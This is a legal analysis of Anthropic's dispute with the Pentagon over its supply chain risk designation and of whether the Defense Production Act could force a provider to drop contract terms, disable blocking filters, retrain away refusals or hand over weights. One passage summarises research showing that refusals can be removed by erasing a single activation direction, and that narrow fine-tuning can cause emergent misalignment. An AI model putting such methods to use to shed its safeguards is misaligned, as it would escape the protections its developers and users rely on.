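Even a company that fits the legal definition of a supply chain risk has constitutional rights. The First Amendment prohibits the government from punishing a company for what it says, and the Fifth Amendment requires a fair procedure ("due process") before the government takes away certain rights. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon and the president had violated both amendments. Judge Lin agreed in August 2026, but the D.C. Circuit, which was reviewing a narrower set of measures, disagreed in September.

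### The retaliation test

Under the test that Lin applied in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a company claiming retaliation must prove that it engaged in constitutionally protected speech, that the government's action would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in that action. If the company proves all three, the government can still win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the speech, not merely that it could have.

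The government's lawyers argued that the case involved no speech, only a refusal to accept a contract term. Lin answered that Amodei had explained Anthropic's limits to Hegseth in person and then to the public, and that the limits on military AI are a matter of public concern. She cited *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court recognised that a union's contract talks with a public employer can raise questions of great public importance.

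The government did not contest the second point. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about dealing with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and the government offered no evidence against that estimate.

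Most of the argument was about motive. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and both men accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. She also thought announcing the punishment on social media, before officials had done the formal paperwork, made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company.

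She had more direct evidence in Michael's memorandum, which he wrote to justify the designation. He wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department, had used the talks for its own public relations, and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". This is harder to dismiss than the insults in the posts because Michael gave the company's public statements as a reason for the designation.

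Lin slightly overstated the point when she wrote that the memorandum relied "principally" on publicity, because Michael also gave other reasons, including Anthropic's insistence on its terms. The press complaint was clearly one of his motives, but it may not have been the main one. Anthropic could still meet the third part of the test, which requires only a substantial motive. The government then had to show that it would have done the same to a company that refused without speaking publicly.

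### Would a quiet refusal have ended the same way?

The government said that it would have taken the same measures without Amodei's public statement. Its best evidence is that Hegseth threatened the designation and a wider cut-off in his ultimatum of 24 February, two days before the statement. This suggests that refusing the term would have been enough to trigger the measures.

Lin pointed out that the ultimatum followed weeks of press coverage. The government's record contains no earlier statement that Anthropic was untrustworthy. The government cited an email in which Michael mentioned a need for "trust", but he was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

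She also relied on what she saw as the government's concession that signing would not have spared Anthropic. That is a fair reading of the position taken by the government's lawyers, but it may not describe what Hegseth intended in February, because his ultimatum offered to spare the company if it signed.

Talks continued until 4 March. The government argued that officials bent on punishing speech would have stopped negotiating once Anthropic went public. But Lin saw two parallel efforts, with Michael working towards a contract by email while Trump and Hegseth punished the company in public. She thought the Pentagon might well have agreed to a quiet deal once it had made its point.

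Another possible explanation is that the Pentagon used the designation as leverage to get the contract term it wanted. That would fit both the ultimatum and the continued talks. It would help the government on the free speech claim, because the motive would be contractual. But it would weaken the government's claim that it feared sabotage, since a buyer who expects a supplier to sabotage its product has little reason to press for a better contract.

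### The D.C. Circuit's reading of the same events

The D.C. Circuit used a similar test, which requires protected speech, a "materially adverse" government action, and proof that the speech caused the action. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Katsas accepted the first two and wrote that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But he and Judge Rao found no causal connection between that advocacy and the exclusion.

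They relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025 and awarded it a large contract. When Amodei published his essay in January 2026, the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when the talks broke down over the "all lawful uses" term.

The majority called some of Hegseth's language "pungent" but said such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether the executive acted lawfully. It noted that, insults aside, his post was about access to Anthropic's models and how "*not to do business*" with the Pentagon. Katsas wrote that "[t]he nub of this dispute was contractual."

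This argument is a persuasive answer to the claim that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for favouring AI regulation, because Hegseth could have done that much earlier. It is less persuasive against Lin's account, in which the Pentagon punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly during the negotiations. Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon, so its date doesn't show which of the two Hegseth was reacting to. A purely contractual motive also doesn't explain why Michael complained about the press.

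The courts also reviewed different measures. The majority reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is obviously connected to a dispute over the Pentagon's contract terms. Lin also reviewed Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with the company. A disagreement about autonomous weapons doesn't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude. The Pentagon might therefore have excluded Anthropic from defence work even if the company had stayed silent, while the wider measures may have been punishment for speaking out.

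Judge Henderson did not decide the free speech question because she had already concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion. If the full D.C. Circuit agrees to rehear the case, it could do the same and leave the disagreement about motive unresolved.

### The Pickering test

The government has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. The rule comes from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a Supreme Court case about a school board that fired a teacher for writing a critical letter to a newspaper. A public employer needs some control over its workforce to function, so courts weigh that need against the employee's right to speak. The Supreme Court extended the test to independent government contractors in 1996.

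Under *Pickering*, a contractor must show that it spoke on a matter of public concern and that its speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the action against it. The government can respond, as under the ordinary test, that it would have acted the same way without the speech. It can also argue that its legitimate administrative interests outweigh the contractor's right to speak, so the government may win even if it acted because of the speech.

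Lin held that the test did not apply, because it covers only decisions that any customer might make, such as ending a contract or declining to award one. Trump had barred Anthropic from all federal work, and Hegseth had tried to stop private companies from trading with it, using powers that only a government has. Lin added that making a public example of one company is a way to control how others behave, which is closer to regulation than to purchasing.

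The government's lawyer made the judge's task easier by conceding at the hearing that *Pickering* does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending contracts, and that the judge should consider the measures as a whole. The case for applying *Pickering* would have been stronger if the Section 3252 designation had been the only measure, because that designation limits only what the Pentagon buys and what goes into its systems.

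Lin then applied *Pickering* anyway and reached the same result. The government's interest was protecting military operations from a supplier it no longer trusted. She accepted that national security is a weighty interest but held that the measures went far beyond the risk, since they reached business unrelated to the military and agencies with no role in national security. She also thought the government's conduct, such as its later talks with Anthropic about Mythos, contradicted its stated fear.

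She had to address a 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling that favored the government on retaliation in a case brought by a federal employees' union. In that case, hostile remarks appeared only in talking points that accompanied an executive order, and the appeals court found that the government would have issued the order even without any hostility. In Anthropic's case, the hostile language was in the orders themselves.

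At the July hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

### The right to a hearing

The due process claim is about how the government reached its decision, so Anthropic could win it even if the government had good reasons. The company first had to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. Damage to a reputation usually isn't enough, but under the "stigma-plus" doctrine it counts if the government also takes away a legal right. The Supreme Court applied this idea in a 1971 case about a law that let officials publicly name people as excessive drinkers and bar others from selling them alcohol.

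Lin relied heavily on a ruling the D.C. Circuit issued on 18 August 2026, nine days before her own. Hesai, a Chinese technology company, had challenged the Pentagon's decision to put it on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The D.C. Circuit held that the label damaged Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts, and that these two harms together deprived it of a protected interest. The Pentagon therefore had to give Hesai notice, disclose the unclassified material it planned to use, and let Hesai respond in writing, unless the Pentagon could show a particular need for urgency.

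Anthropic's situation was similar. The designation treated the company as a potential saboteur, and the combined measures took away its right to compete for federal work. The government replied that the company had suffered no real stigma, since its revenue grew in the spring. Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction had blocked the measures by then.

She also thought an earlier hearing would have made a mistake less likely, because Anthropic could have corrected the Pentagon's belief that the company could interfere with installed copies of Claude. Anthropic knew in February that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

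The government said it was enough that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration within 30 days or go to court. Lin held that the government can act first and hold a hearing afterwards only when it has a strong reason, such as stopping a suspected terrorist group from moving its money before officials can freeze it. She saw no comparable urgency. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude, so it could have waited to install one until it had heard Anthropic's response. Secrecy was not an obstacle either, because the government later filed its entire record on the public docket.

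### Was notice afterwards enough?

The D.C. Circuit rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had "promptly notified" Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a fair opportunity to contest them. Section 4713 allows notice after the decision only when "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action.

After Hegseth reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, Anthropic filed a second, "protective" petition against that decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court considered the two petitions together.

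The Pentagon's exchange with Anthropic before the June decision gave the company more of a hearing than it had received under Section 3252 by the time it sued in San Francisco. But the exchange came after the exclusion took effect, so its fairness depends on whether the Pentagon was right to act first. In April the same three judges said one of the case's "novel and difficult questions" was what counts as an urgent interest, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, Bot Mutiny reported.

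The Pentagon could have sent Anthropic its reasons and waited a few days for an answer without losing any protection it had. The best argument for urgency is the war with Iran, which began on 28 February, because the Pentagon was using Claude in that war and had come to distrust Anthropic. But it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and Michael was still negotiating with Amodei.

If Anthropic won only because it lacked proper notice, the ruling might not achieve much. In the *Hesai* case, the D.C. Circuit left the label in place and sent the case back to the Pentagon to follow a proper procedure. The Pentagon could argue that its exchange with Anthropic between March and June already served as that procedure. However, Hegseth had ended his 27 February post with "This decision is final," and a company has less chance of changing an official's mind after he has committed himself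 in public.

### When courts accept a security rationale

Judges usually defer to the executive on national security because it has access to intelligence and expertise that they lack, but they are also supposed to reject a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, written before either final ruling, describes the tension between two Supreme Court decisions on this point.

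In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld the president's restrictions on entry from several mostly Muslim countries, despite his earlier statements about Muslims. It asked only whether the policy was plausibly related to the government's stated security objective. A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Court rejected the commerce secretary's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. He had said it would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court said judges need not be more naive than ordinary citizens, and it found a "significant mismatch" between his decision and that explanation.

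The D.C. Circuit majority took an approach similar to the one in *Hawaii*. It gave little weight to Hegseth's rhetoric, found a reason connected to security, and left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

Lin relied on the census case. Hegseth had ordered the designation before anyone wrote down a reason, and officials completed the paperwork within two business days. The government compared this to a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court had allowed an official to reach a decision he already favoured, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering. Michael's explanation also changed. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates.

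Just Security proposes reconciling the two precedents by asking what kind of decision the executive made. Courts would defer to operational judgments, such as whether to use Claude in a weapons system. When the government imposes a legal penalty, courts would ask whether the penalty fits the stated risk and whether the record supports the government's explanation.

This works well for Hegseth's ban on private business, which no judgment about military software could justify. It works less well for the Section 4713 exclusion, which is partly a decision about the Pentagon's own systems and partly a penalty that stops other companies from using Anthropic for Pentagon work. Judges could reasonably disagree about which part matters more.

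In his dissent in the census case, Justice Clarence Thomas warned that political opponents can always accuse officials of bad faith, so judges who look for pretext may second-guess every controversial decision. That concern is serious when the evidence is secret or depends on guessing what an official thought, but it matters less here because Lin relied mainly on public posts and the government's own documents.

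Courts can also hear constitutional claims when the government cites national security, unless Congress has clearly ruled them out (*Webster v. Doe*, 1988). According to Lawfare, the limits on court review in Section 3252 don't mention constitutional claims.

### What a quieter government could do

Suppose a future administration has the same dispute with an AI supplier but says nothing in public and sends the company its reasons in advance. The answers below are inferences from each court's reasoning.

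| Measure | Judge Lin's reasoning | D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using the model and buy from a company that accepts all lawful uses | Lawful | Lawful |
| Exclude the supplier from Pentagon contracts and subcontracts as a supply chain risk | Unlawful under Section 3252 without a specific reason to expect sabotage | Lawful under Section 4713 if its training makes the model refuse some tasks |
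| Tell every federal agency to stop using the model | Possibly lawful if the company's speech is not the reason | The court did not review such an order |
| Forbid defence contractors to do any business with the supplier | Unlawful | Section 4713 gives no such power |
| End a contract because the company criticised the president | Unlawful | Probably unlawful if the company can prove the motive |

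Staying silent and giving advance notice would help the government in both courts. Under Lin's reasoning, they would remove the due process problem and most of the evidence of retaliation, but the government would still lose on Section 3252 because an openly stubborn supplier is not an adversary. Under the majority's reading of Section 4713, the Pentagon has already won without them, but giving notice first would spare it from proving urgency, which Anthropic is now contesting.

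The order to all agencies is the least certain case. Lin blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's order because it was retaliatory and came without a hearing. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that he had no constitutional authority to issue it, because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his powers. A calmly worded order with a plausible purchasing reason might therefore survive in court.

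Retaliation is just as unlawful when officials keep quiet about it, but it is much harder to prove. Lin's finding depended on posts and a memorandum that more careful officials would not have written. Without them, Anthropic would have had to rely mostly on the timing, from which the two courts drew opposite conclusions.

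## Can the government force a provider to remove safeguards?

A supply chain designation excludes a company from defence work without changing its model. Compelled access would require the company to supply the government on the government's terms, possibly with a different model. Hegseth threatened to compel access under the Defense Production Act in February 2026 but never did so, and no order under the Act against any AI provider had become public by early December. No court has therefore decided whether the Act covers a model's safeguards, and the answers below are predictions based on its text, the regulations under it and older cases.

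### What has happened to the Act since February

The administration has used the Act in two other ways, neither of which resembles an order to an unwilling supplier. In April, Trump issued memos invoking it for oil, coal power and natural gas, according to Axios' *Trump invokes Cold War law in move to boost energy supply* (2026). The memos relied on Title III, which offers companies loans, purchases and subsidies, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In June, he issued a finding about the defence industry, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The finding's wording matches the Act's provision on voluntary agreements with companies.

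In November the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Act as leverage to get Jensen Huang reinstated as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. A Pentagon official said the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The Act gives the president no power over a company's personnel, but an administration official told the Washington Post that it could force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military work (The Jerusalem Post, *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*). If the report is accurate, officials thought threatening to use the Act could be useful even when it gave them no power to order what they wanted.

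Trump said in September that the Act and other existing laws already let the government deal with threats from AI. Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that experts warned nobody had tested these laws on the most advanced models.

The Act's main powers are also temporary. They were due to end on 30 September 2026, but a section of the stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended them to 11 December. Congress usually renews the Act, and Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, has counted at least 53 renewals. But Congress let the powers lapse in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new compulsory contracts but can arguably still place orders under contracts that already carry a priority rating, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts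 and Orders*.

A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit its compulsory powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Under current law, the president needs only to consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The limit would only modestly restrain the president in a dispute like Anthropic's, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

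### How a compulsory order works

The compulsory powers are in Title I. The government routinely uses only one of them, the priority order, which moves a defence customer to the front of the queue. An AI company under such an order would have to serve the Pentagon before its commercial customers when computing capacity was short. Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract it doesn't want. Finally, it lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities, as the government did during the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who found that the government has barely used the allocation power since then.

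Under Commerce Department regulations (15 C.F.R. part 700), a priority order is rated either DO, the ordinary rating, or DX, for programmes of the highest urgency. The supplier must normally accept or reject a DO order within 15 working days and a DX order within 10, and must explain any rejection in writing. It may not charge higher prices or impose different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order.

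The two relevant grounds for rejection allow a supplier to refuse a buyer who is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment", or an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". But these grounds apply only if Commerce has not directed otherwise. Commerce could tell Anthropic to accept the order anyway, and Anthropic would then have to argue that the statute itself does not allow such an order.

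The allocation power is broader on paper, since the president may allocate "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. But the same Commerce regulations reserve allocation for cases where priority orders cannot meet defence needs because supply is too short, or where those orders would severely disrupt the civilian economy. Claude was not in short supply in that sense. The Pentagon already had it, and one customer's use does not leave less for others, except by taking up the computers needed to run it. The power was designed for materials such as copper, and using it for this kind of product would be strange. Hegseth would also have needed help from the commerce secretary, who controls allocation of most industrial goods and services under a 2012 executive order.

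Title I also requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential, but only when the government controls the material's general distribution in the marketplace. An order for one military customer would not do that, so it would not require the finding. The Congressional Research Service describes the condition more broadly, as applying to any use of Title I.

Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and, for individuals, up to a year in prison. A large AI developer could easily pay the fine, but its executives would risk prison, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction. Rozenshtein therefore thinks Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and immediately asked a judge to suspend the order, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees.

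Under Section 707 of the Act, no one is liable for damages or penalties for acts that result from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A commercial customer whose service Anthropic delayed to comply with an order could not easily sue for breach of contract. This protection is permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists Section 707 among the provisions exempt from the expiry date. However, Section 707 provides only a defence against liability. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), makers of the defoliant Agent Orange wanted the government to repay them for settling veterans' lawsuits, but the Supreme Court held that Section 707 contained no promise to do so.

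### Supplying Claude without the two contract terms

In its negotiations, the Pentagon made the least intrusive demand, which was for the existing model without the two bans. Anthropic would not have to do any engineering to comply.

The legal dispute is about whether Claude without the restrictions is the same product as Claude with them. The government would argue that it is, because removing a contract clause doesn't change the model. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. It could also argue that the restrictions are "regularly established terms of sale", since the Pentagon had bought Claude under them from the start. The government could reply that the phrase refers to matters such as price and delivery, and that Anthropic had no fixed terms because it had already waived most of its policy for one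 customer.

Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power "arguably tilts" the argument towards the government, while Bullock thinks neither side is certain to win. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University's policy accelerator, is much more doubtful. According to Grantham-Philips in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, he said the government had never used the Act to "dictate" a company's terms of service and that the plan looked "very out of bounds". A power can be lawful even if nobody has used it before, so Dodge's point about history is weaker than his point about the text. But Rozenshtein's view depends heavily on allocation, and Commerce's regulations require a shortage, which makes that route harder than the statute alone suggests. The government would have a better chance if Commerce changed those regulations first.

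An order like this would have let the Pentagon alone decide whether to use Claude for those purposes, without making the model more reliable.

### Switching off a blocking system

If a provider's monitoring system can block requests, an order to switch it off for one customer would require the provider to change settings and do some testing, but not to build a new model.

This demand would have been pointless for Claude Gov in 2026 because its monitoring layer could not block anything. The demand would matter to an agency using the commercial service, or to the Pentagon if a later version of Claude Gov included a blocking system.

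The government might find this order easier to defend than an order to drop the contract terms, even though it concerns a technical safeguard. Anthropic supplies Claude Gov without a blocking layer, so it would struggle to call such a service "an item not supplied". It could argue that it offers this arrangement only to vetted customers who accept its usage policy, and that the policy is part of the package. A provider that had never switched off its blocking system for anyone would have a stronger objection.

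The consequences of removing a safeguard depend on what it blocks and who is exempted. A military laboratory studying defences against nerve agents has a good reason to ask about them, and a filter that treats its questions like a terrorist's obstructs that work. Switching the filter off for a whole department of three million people would be much riskier, because the provider would no longer catch misuse by a disloyal employee or someone using a stolen account. The government could reduce that risk by limiting the order to named users, but the Act does not require it to.

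### Retraining the model to stop refusing

If the refusals come from training rather than a separate filter, the provider has to produce a different model. It would collect examples of requests that Claude declines, train a copy to answer them, and check that the copy still worked. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would then test it as they test any new version.

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, describe safety training as part of the model's architecture and say that removing it would create "a fundamentally different system" that behaves unpredictably where mistakes are most dangerous. The technical evidence is mixed. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, suppressed refusals in 13 openly available chat models by erasing one pattern in their internal activity, and the models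 lost little of their other ability. But when Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Removing refusals can therefore be easy, but it may also change the model's other behaviour.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act can force a company to make something it does not already make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said it can. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to state this clearly, and it did not. The government's best textual argument is that the Act covers services and defines them to include the "development" of a critical technology item. A retraining order could count as an order for that service.

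Anthropic had already built Claude Gov, which helps the government's case because it shows that the company adapts models for government work. Anthropic would have to argue that it offers some adaptations but not others, and that removing safeguards is one it doesn't offer.

Past uses of the Act are similar but don't settle the question. In 2020 Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators, which the company had never produced. But General Motors had already started work on them with a ventilator manufacturer, so no court had to decide whether it could refuse. The companies that made Agent Orange had sold its two main ingredients commercially, and they mixed them to the military's formula under priority-rated contracts. This is a fair analogy for a retrained model, which also combines familiar parts to a buyer's specification. But the Supreme Court case over Agent Orange was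 about who should pay afterwards, not whether the companies could have refused.

Dodge says that the government has never used the Act to compel a company to provide a product it considered unsafe. Rozenshtein finds retraining harder to justify than dropping contract terms, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, senior Democrats on the committee that oversees the Act, objected that Congress passed it to mobilise the country's industrial resources in emergencies.

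Some opponents of government regulation made a similar objection after President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers in 2023 to make AI developers report safety tests, an order that Trump later repealed. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible production crises and that Biden was stretching it to regulate AI. If that objection was sound, it applies even more strongly to an order that makes a developer rebuild its product.

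### Handing over the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in files that anyone with suitable computers and software can run. With the weights, the Pentagon could retrain Claude on its own and would no longer depend on Anthropic's engineers for that version. Anthropic would have to supply the files, and probably the software and instructions for running them.

The Pentagon already used installed copies of Claude, but permission to use an installed model does not include permission to copy its weights, take it apart or train a rival from it. Anthropic could argue that Claude's weights are clearly "an item not supplied", because it sells access to the model and has never sold the weights.

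The government could point to the Act's definition of "materials", which includes products and some technical information. It might also describe a transfer as a form of allocation. Biden's 2023 order is little help because it called for companies to report on their weights, including how they protected them, but not to hand over the weights.

The Act's history weakens the government's case for this demand. The 1950 version had a separate Title II, which let the president requisition property. Congress let Title II expire in 1953 while renewing Title I, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. If allocation already allowed the government to take a company's property, Title II would have been largely unnecessary. A court could conclude that Congress ended the power to seize property while keeping the power to direct production.

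Government possession of the weights would also create a new security problem. A thief who copied them from a government system could run the model indefinitely, without the provider's monitoring. Anthropic could reasonably ask who would pay for a leak, since Section 707 protects the company from claims by others but does not compensate it for its own loss.

### When the president acts without Congress

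If the Act does not authorise an order, the president cannot rely solely on his responsibility for national defence. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The government argued that a strike would endanger troops in the field, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave Truman the power to seize the mills.

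When Truman seized the steel mills, the requisition title of the Defense Production Act was still in force. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using that title and called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Truman therefore lost when a seizure statute was available but he had not followed it. Congress has since removed the title, so a president who relied on the Act to seize a model's weights now would have no seizure title to invoke.

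Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown* has become the usual guide to presidential power. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, weakest when he acts against its will, and in between when Congress has been silent. An order to serve the Pentagon first would fall into the strongest category, while an order to hand over model weights might well fall into the weakest.

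A government lawyer would point to a section of the 1948 Selective Service Act that remains law and lets the president place compulsory orders for military "articles or materials". If the company refuses, the president may take over and run the plant that makes them, in return for fair compensation. An administration could conceivably apply this to a data centre. But the section allows the government to run a facility to fill an order, which is different from keeping a permanent copy of the owner's most valuable product.

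Courts may also ask for clear authority under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have plain permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. It would do little to block an ordinary priority order, because Congress obviously meant to allow those. It is a more serious obstacle to retraining, because the government would be relying on a definition of "services" for the power to redesign AI systems.

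The government could argue that the doctrine does not apply to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied it to national security or foreign policy, and that Congress usually intends to give the president wide discretion in those areas. Not all the other justices share that view. The design of a commercial product also may not count as a national security matter merely because the military wants to buy it.

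### Would retraining compel speech?

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people express views they reject. Anthropic would argue that it expresses its values through the principles it writes for Claude and the training based on them. An order to train those values out would then force Anthropic to produce a model whose output contradicts the company's beliefs.

The closest recent case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned state laws on how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court recognised that a platform can express itself by choosing what to include and leave out, even when it uses algorithms. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the First Amendment would still protect those choices if a company left them to an AI system. Anthropic has a better answer to that question than many companies would, because people deliberately chose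 and wrote its model's principles, although the connection between those principles and any particular response is looser.

Judges have also treated computer code as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York held that code is protected because programmers use it to communicate, but that the government may regulate what the code does. The defendant had published a program for defeating the copy protection on DVDs, and he lost. The government would use the same reasoning to argue that it is regulating what Claude does, such as classifying a radar image, and not Anthropic's views on war.

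That argument is strong for a narrow military function and weaker for a general change in the model's values. An order to train Claude to stop refusing to label vehicles in photographs would make the provider express very little opinion, while an order to train it to defend mass surveillance whenever anyone objected would make the provider express a good deal. The first kind of order is much more likely and would be easier to justify.

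The speech argument is weaker still against the demand to drop two contract terms. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to giving military recruiters the same access as other employers because they opposed the military's policy on gay service members. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that letting recruiters in was conduct, not speech, and that the schools remained free to say what they thought of the policy. Anthropic could likewise supply Claude under protest and publish its objections. An order to retrain the model would differ, because the provider would have to build something, whereas the schools only had to admit recruiters.

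Requiring Anthropic to hand over the model's weights might raise the least difficulty of this kind, because the government would do its own retraining and Anthropic's staff would not have to write anything new. The company's main complaint would be about property.

### Paying for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over data a pesticide company had submitted to regulators, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. A model's weights would probably qualify, since the developer spends heavily to produce them and keeps them secret.

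Having to pay compensation doesn't stop the government from lawfully taking property. The Court held that Monsanto could not get an injunction against a taking that Congress had authorised if it could sue for payment afterwards. So a provider that wanted to keep its weights rather than be paid for them would first have to show that no statute allowed the government to take them.

The price would be hard to settle. Anthropic would still have its own copy and could go on selling Claude, so the government might offer something like a licence fee. Anthropic would reply that a secret loses much of its value once somebody else holds it, especially if the holder may share it with competitors. But an order to supply the existing model would normally come with a contract price, so compensation would be an issue only if that price was unfair or the government imposed some further loss.

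### The Apple–FBI dispute

No court has considered an order to remove an AI model's safeguards, but in 2016 the government tried to make Apple defeat its own safeguards on an iPhone. On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, before police shot them dead. The FBI recovered the iPhone that Farook's employer, the county, had issued to him. It had a search warrant and the county's consent, but not the passcode. The phone imposed growing delays between guesses and might erase its data after ten wrong ones.

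On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help by writing software that would disable the automatic erasure, remove the delays and let the FBI enter passcode guesses electronically. The software was to work only on that phone, and Apple could load it at its own premises. The FBI would then try combinations until one worked.

The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help investigators record the numbers that suspects dialled. Since then, courts have asked how closely the company is connected to the case, how heavy the burden on it would be, and whether the government needs the help.

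Apple asked Pym to withdraw the order. It estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to make the software, and it warned that the government would soon want the same for other phones. It argued that Congress had never given courts such a power, and that forcing it to write code and digitally sign it as genuine Apple software was compelled speech. The government replied that Apple had designed the lock, controlled what software the phone would accept, and faced a small burden for a company of its size.

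On 29 February, before Pym ruled on Apple's objection, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in New York, decided a similar dispute the other way. He refused to make Apple extract data from a drug suspect's iPhone, even though the phone ran an older operating system, so Apple could do it without writing new software and had helped with such phones many times before. Orenstein pointed out that Congress had passed a detailed law in 1994 on what communications companies must do for investigators, had left companies like Apple out of the relevant duties, and had debated extending them without doing so. The government, he wrote in a passage quoted by Rozenshtein, wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

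Neither case reached an appeals court. The day before a hearing in March, the government told Pym that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later it said the method had worked, and she cancelled her order. In New York, the government asked a district judge to overrule Orenstein, but dropped the request in April after somebody gave investigators the passcode. The two magistrate judges had disagreed, and neither opinion binds any other court.

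The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not fully explored its other options before asking the court to compel Apple. That finding would have been relevant to whether the FBI needed Apple's help, but no court went on to decide that question.

### Unlocking a phone and retraining a model

An order to retrain Claude would resemble Pym's order in the most important practical respect. In both cases, the government wants a company's engineers to create software that the company has chosen not to make and that would defeat a protection it deliberately built. Apple said this would harm customers who relied on the lock, and an AI provider could make a similar argument about people who rely on its model's limits.

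The All Writs Act only helps courts carry out powers they already have, and Orenstein objected that the government was using it to create a new one. In the Defense Production Act, however, Congress expressly gave the president power to compel companies. Rozenshtein therefore thinks the government would start from a stronger legal position against an AI provider than the FBI did, although a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product. Orenstein's reasoning would be most useful to a provider resisting a demand for weights, since Congress once granted the power to make such demands and then let it lapse.

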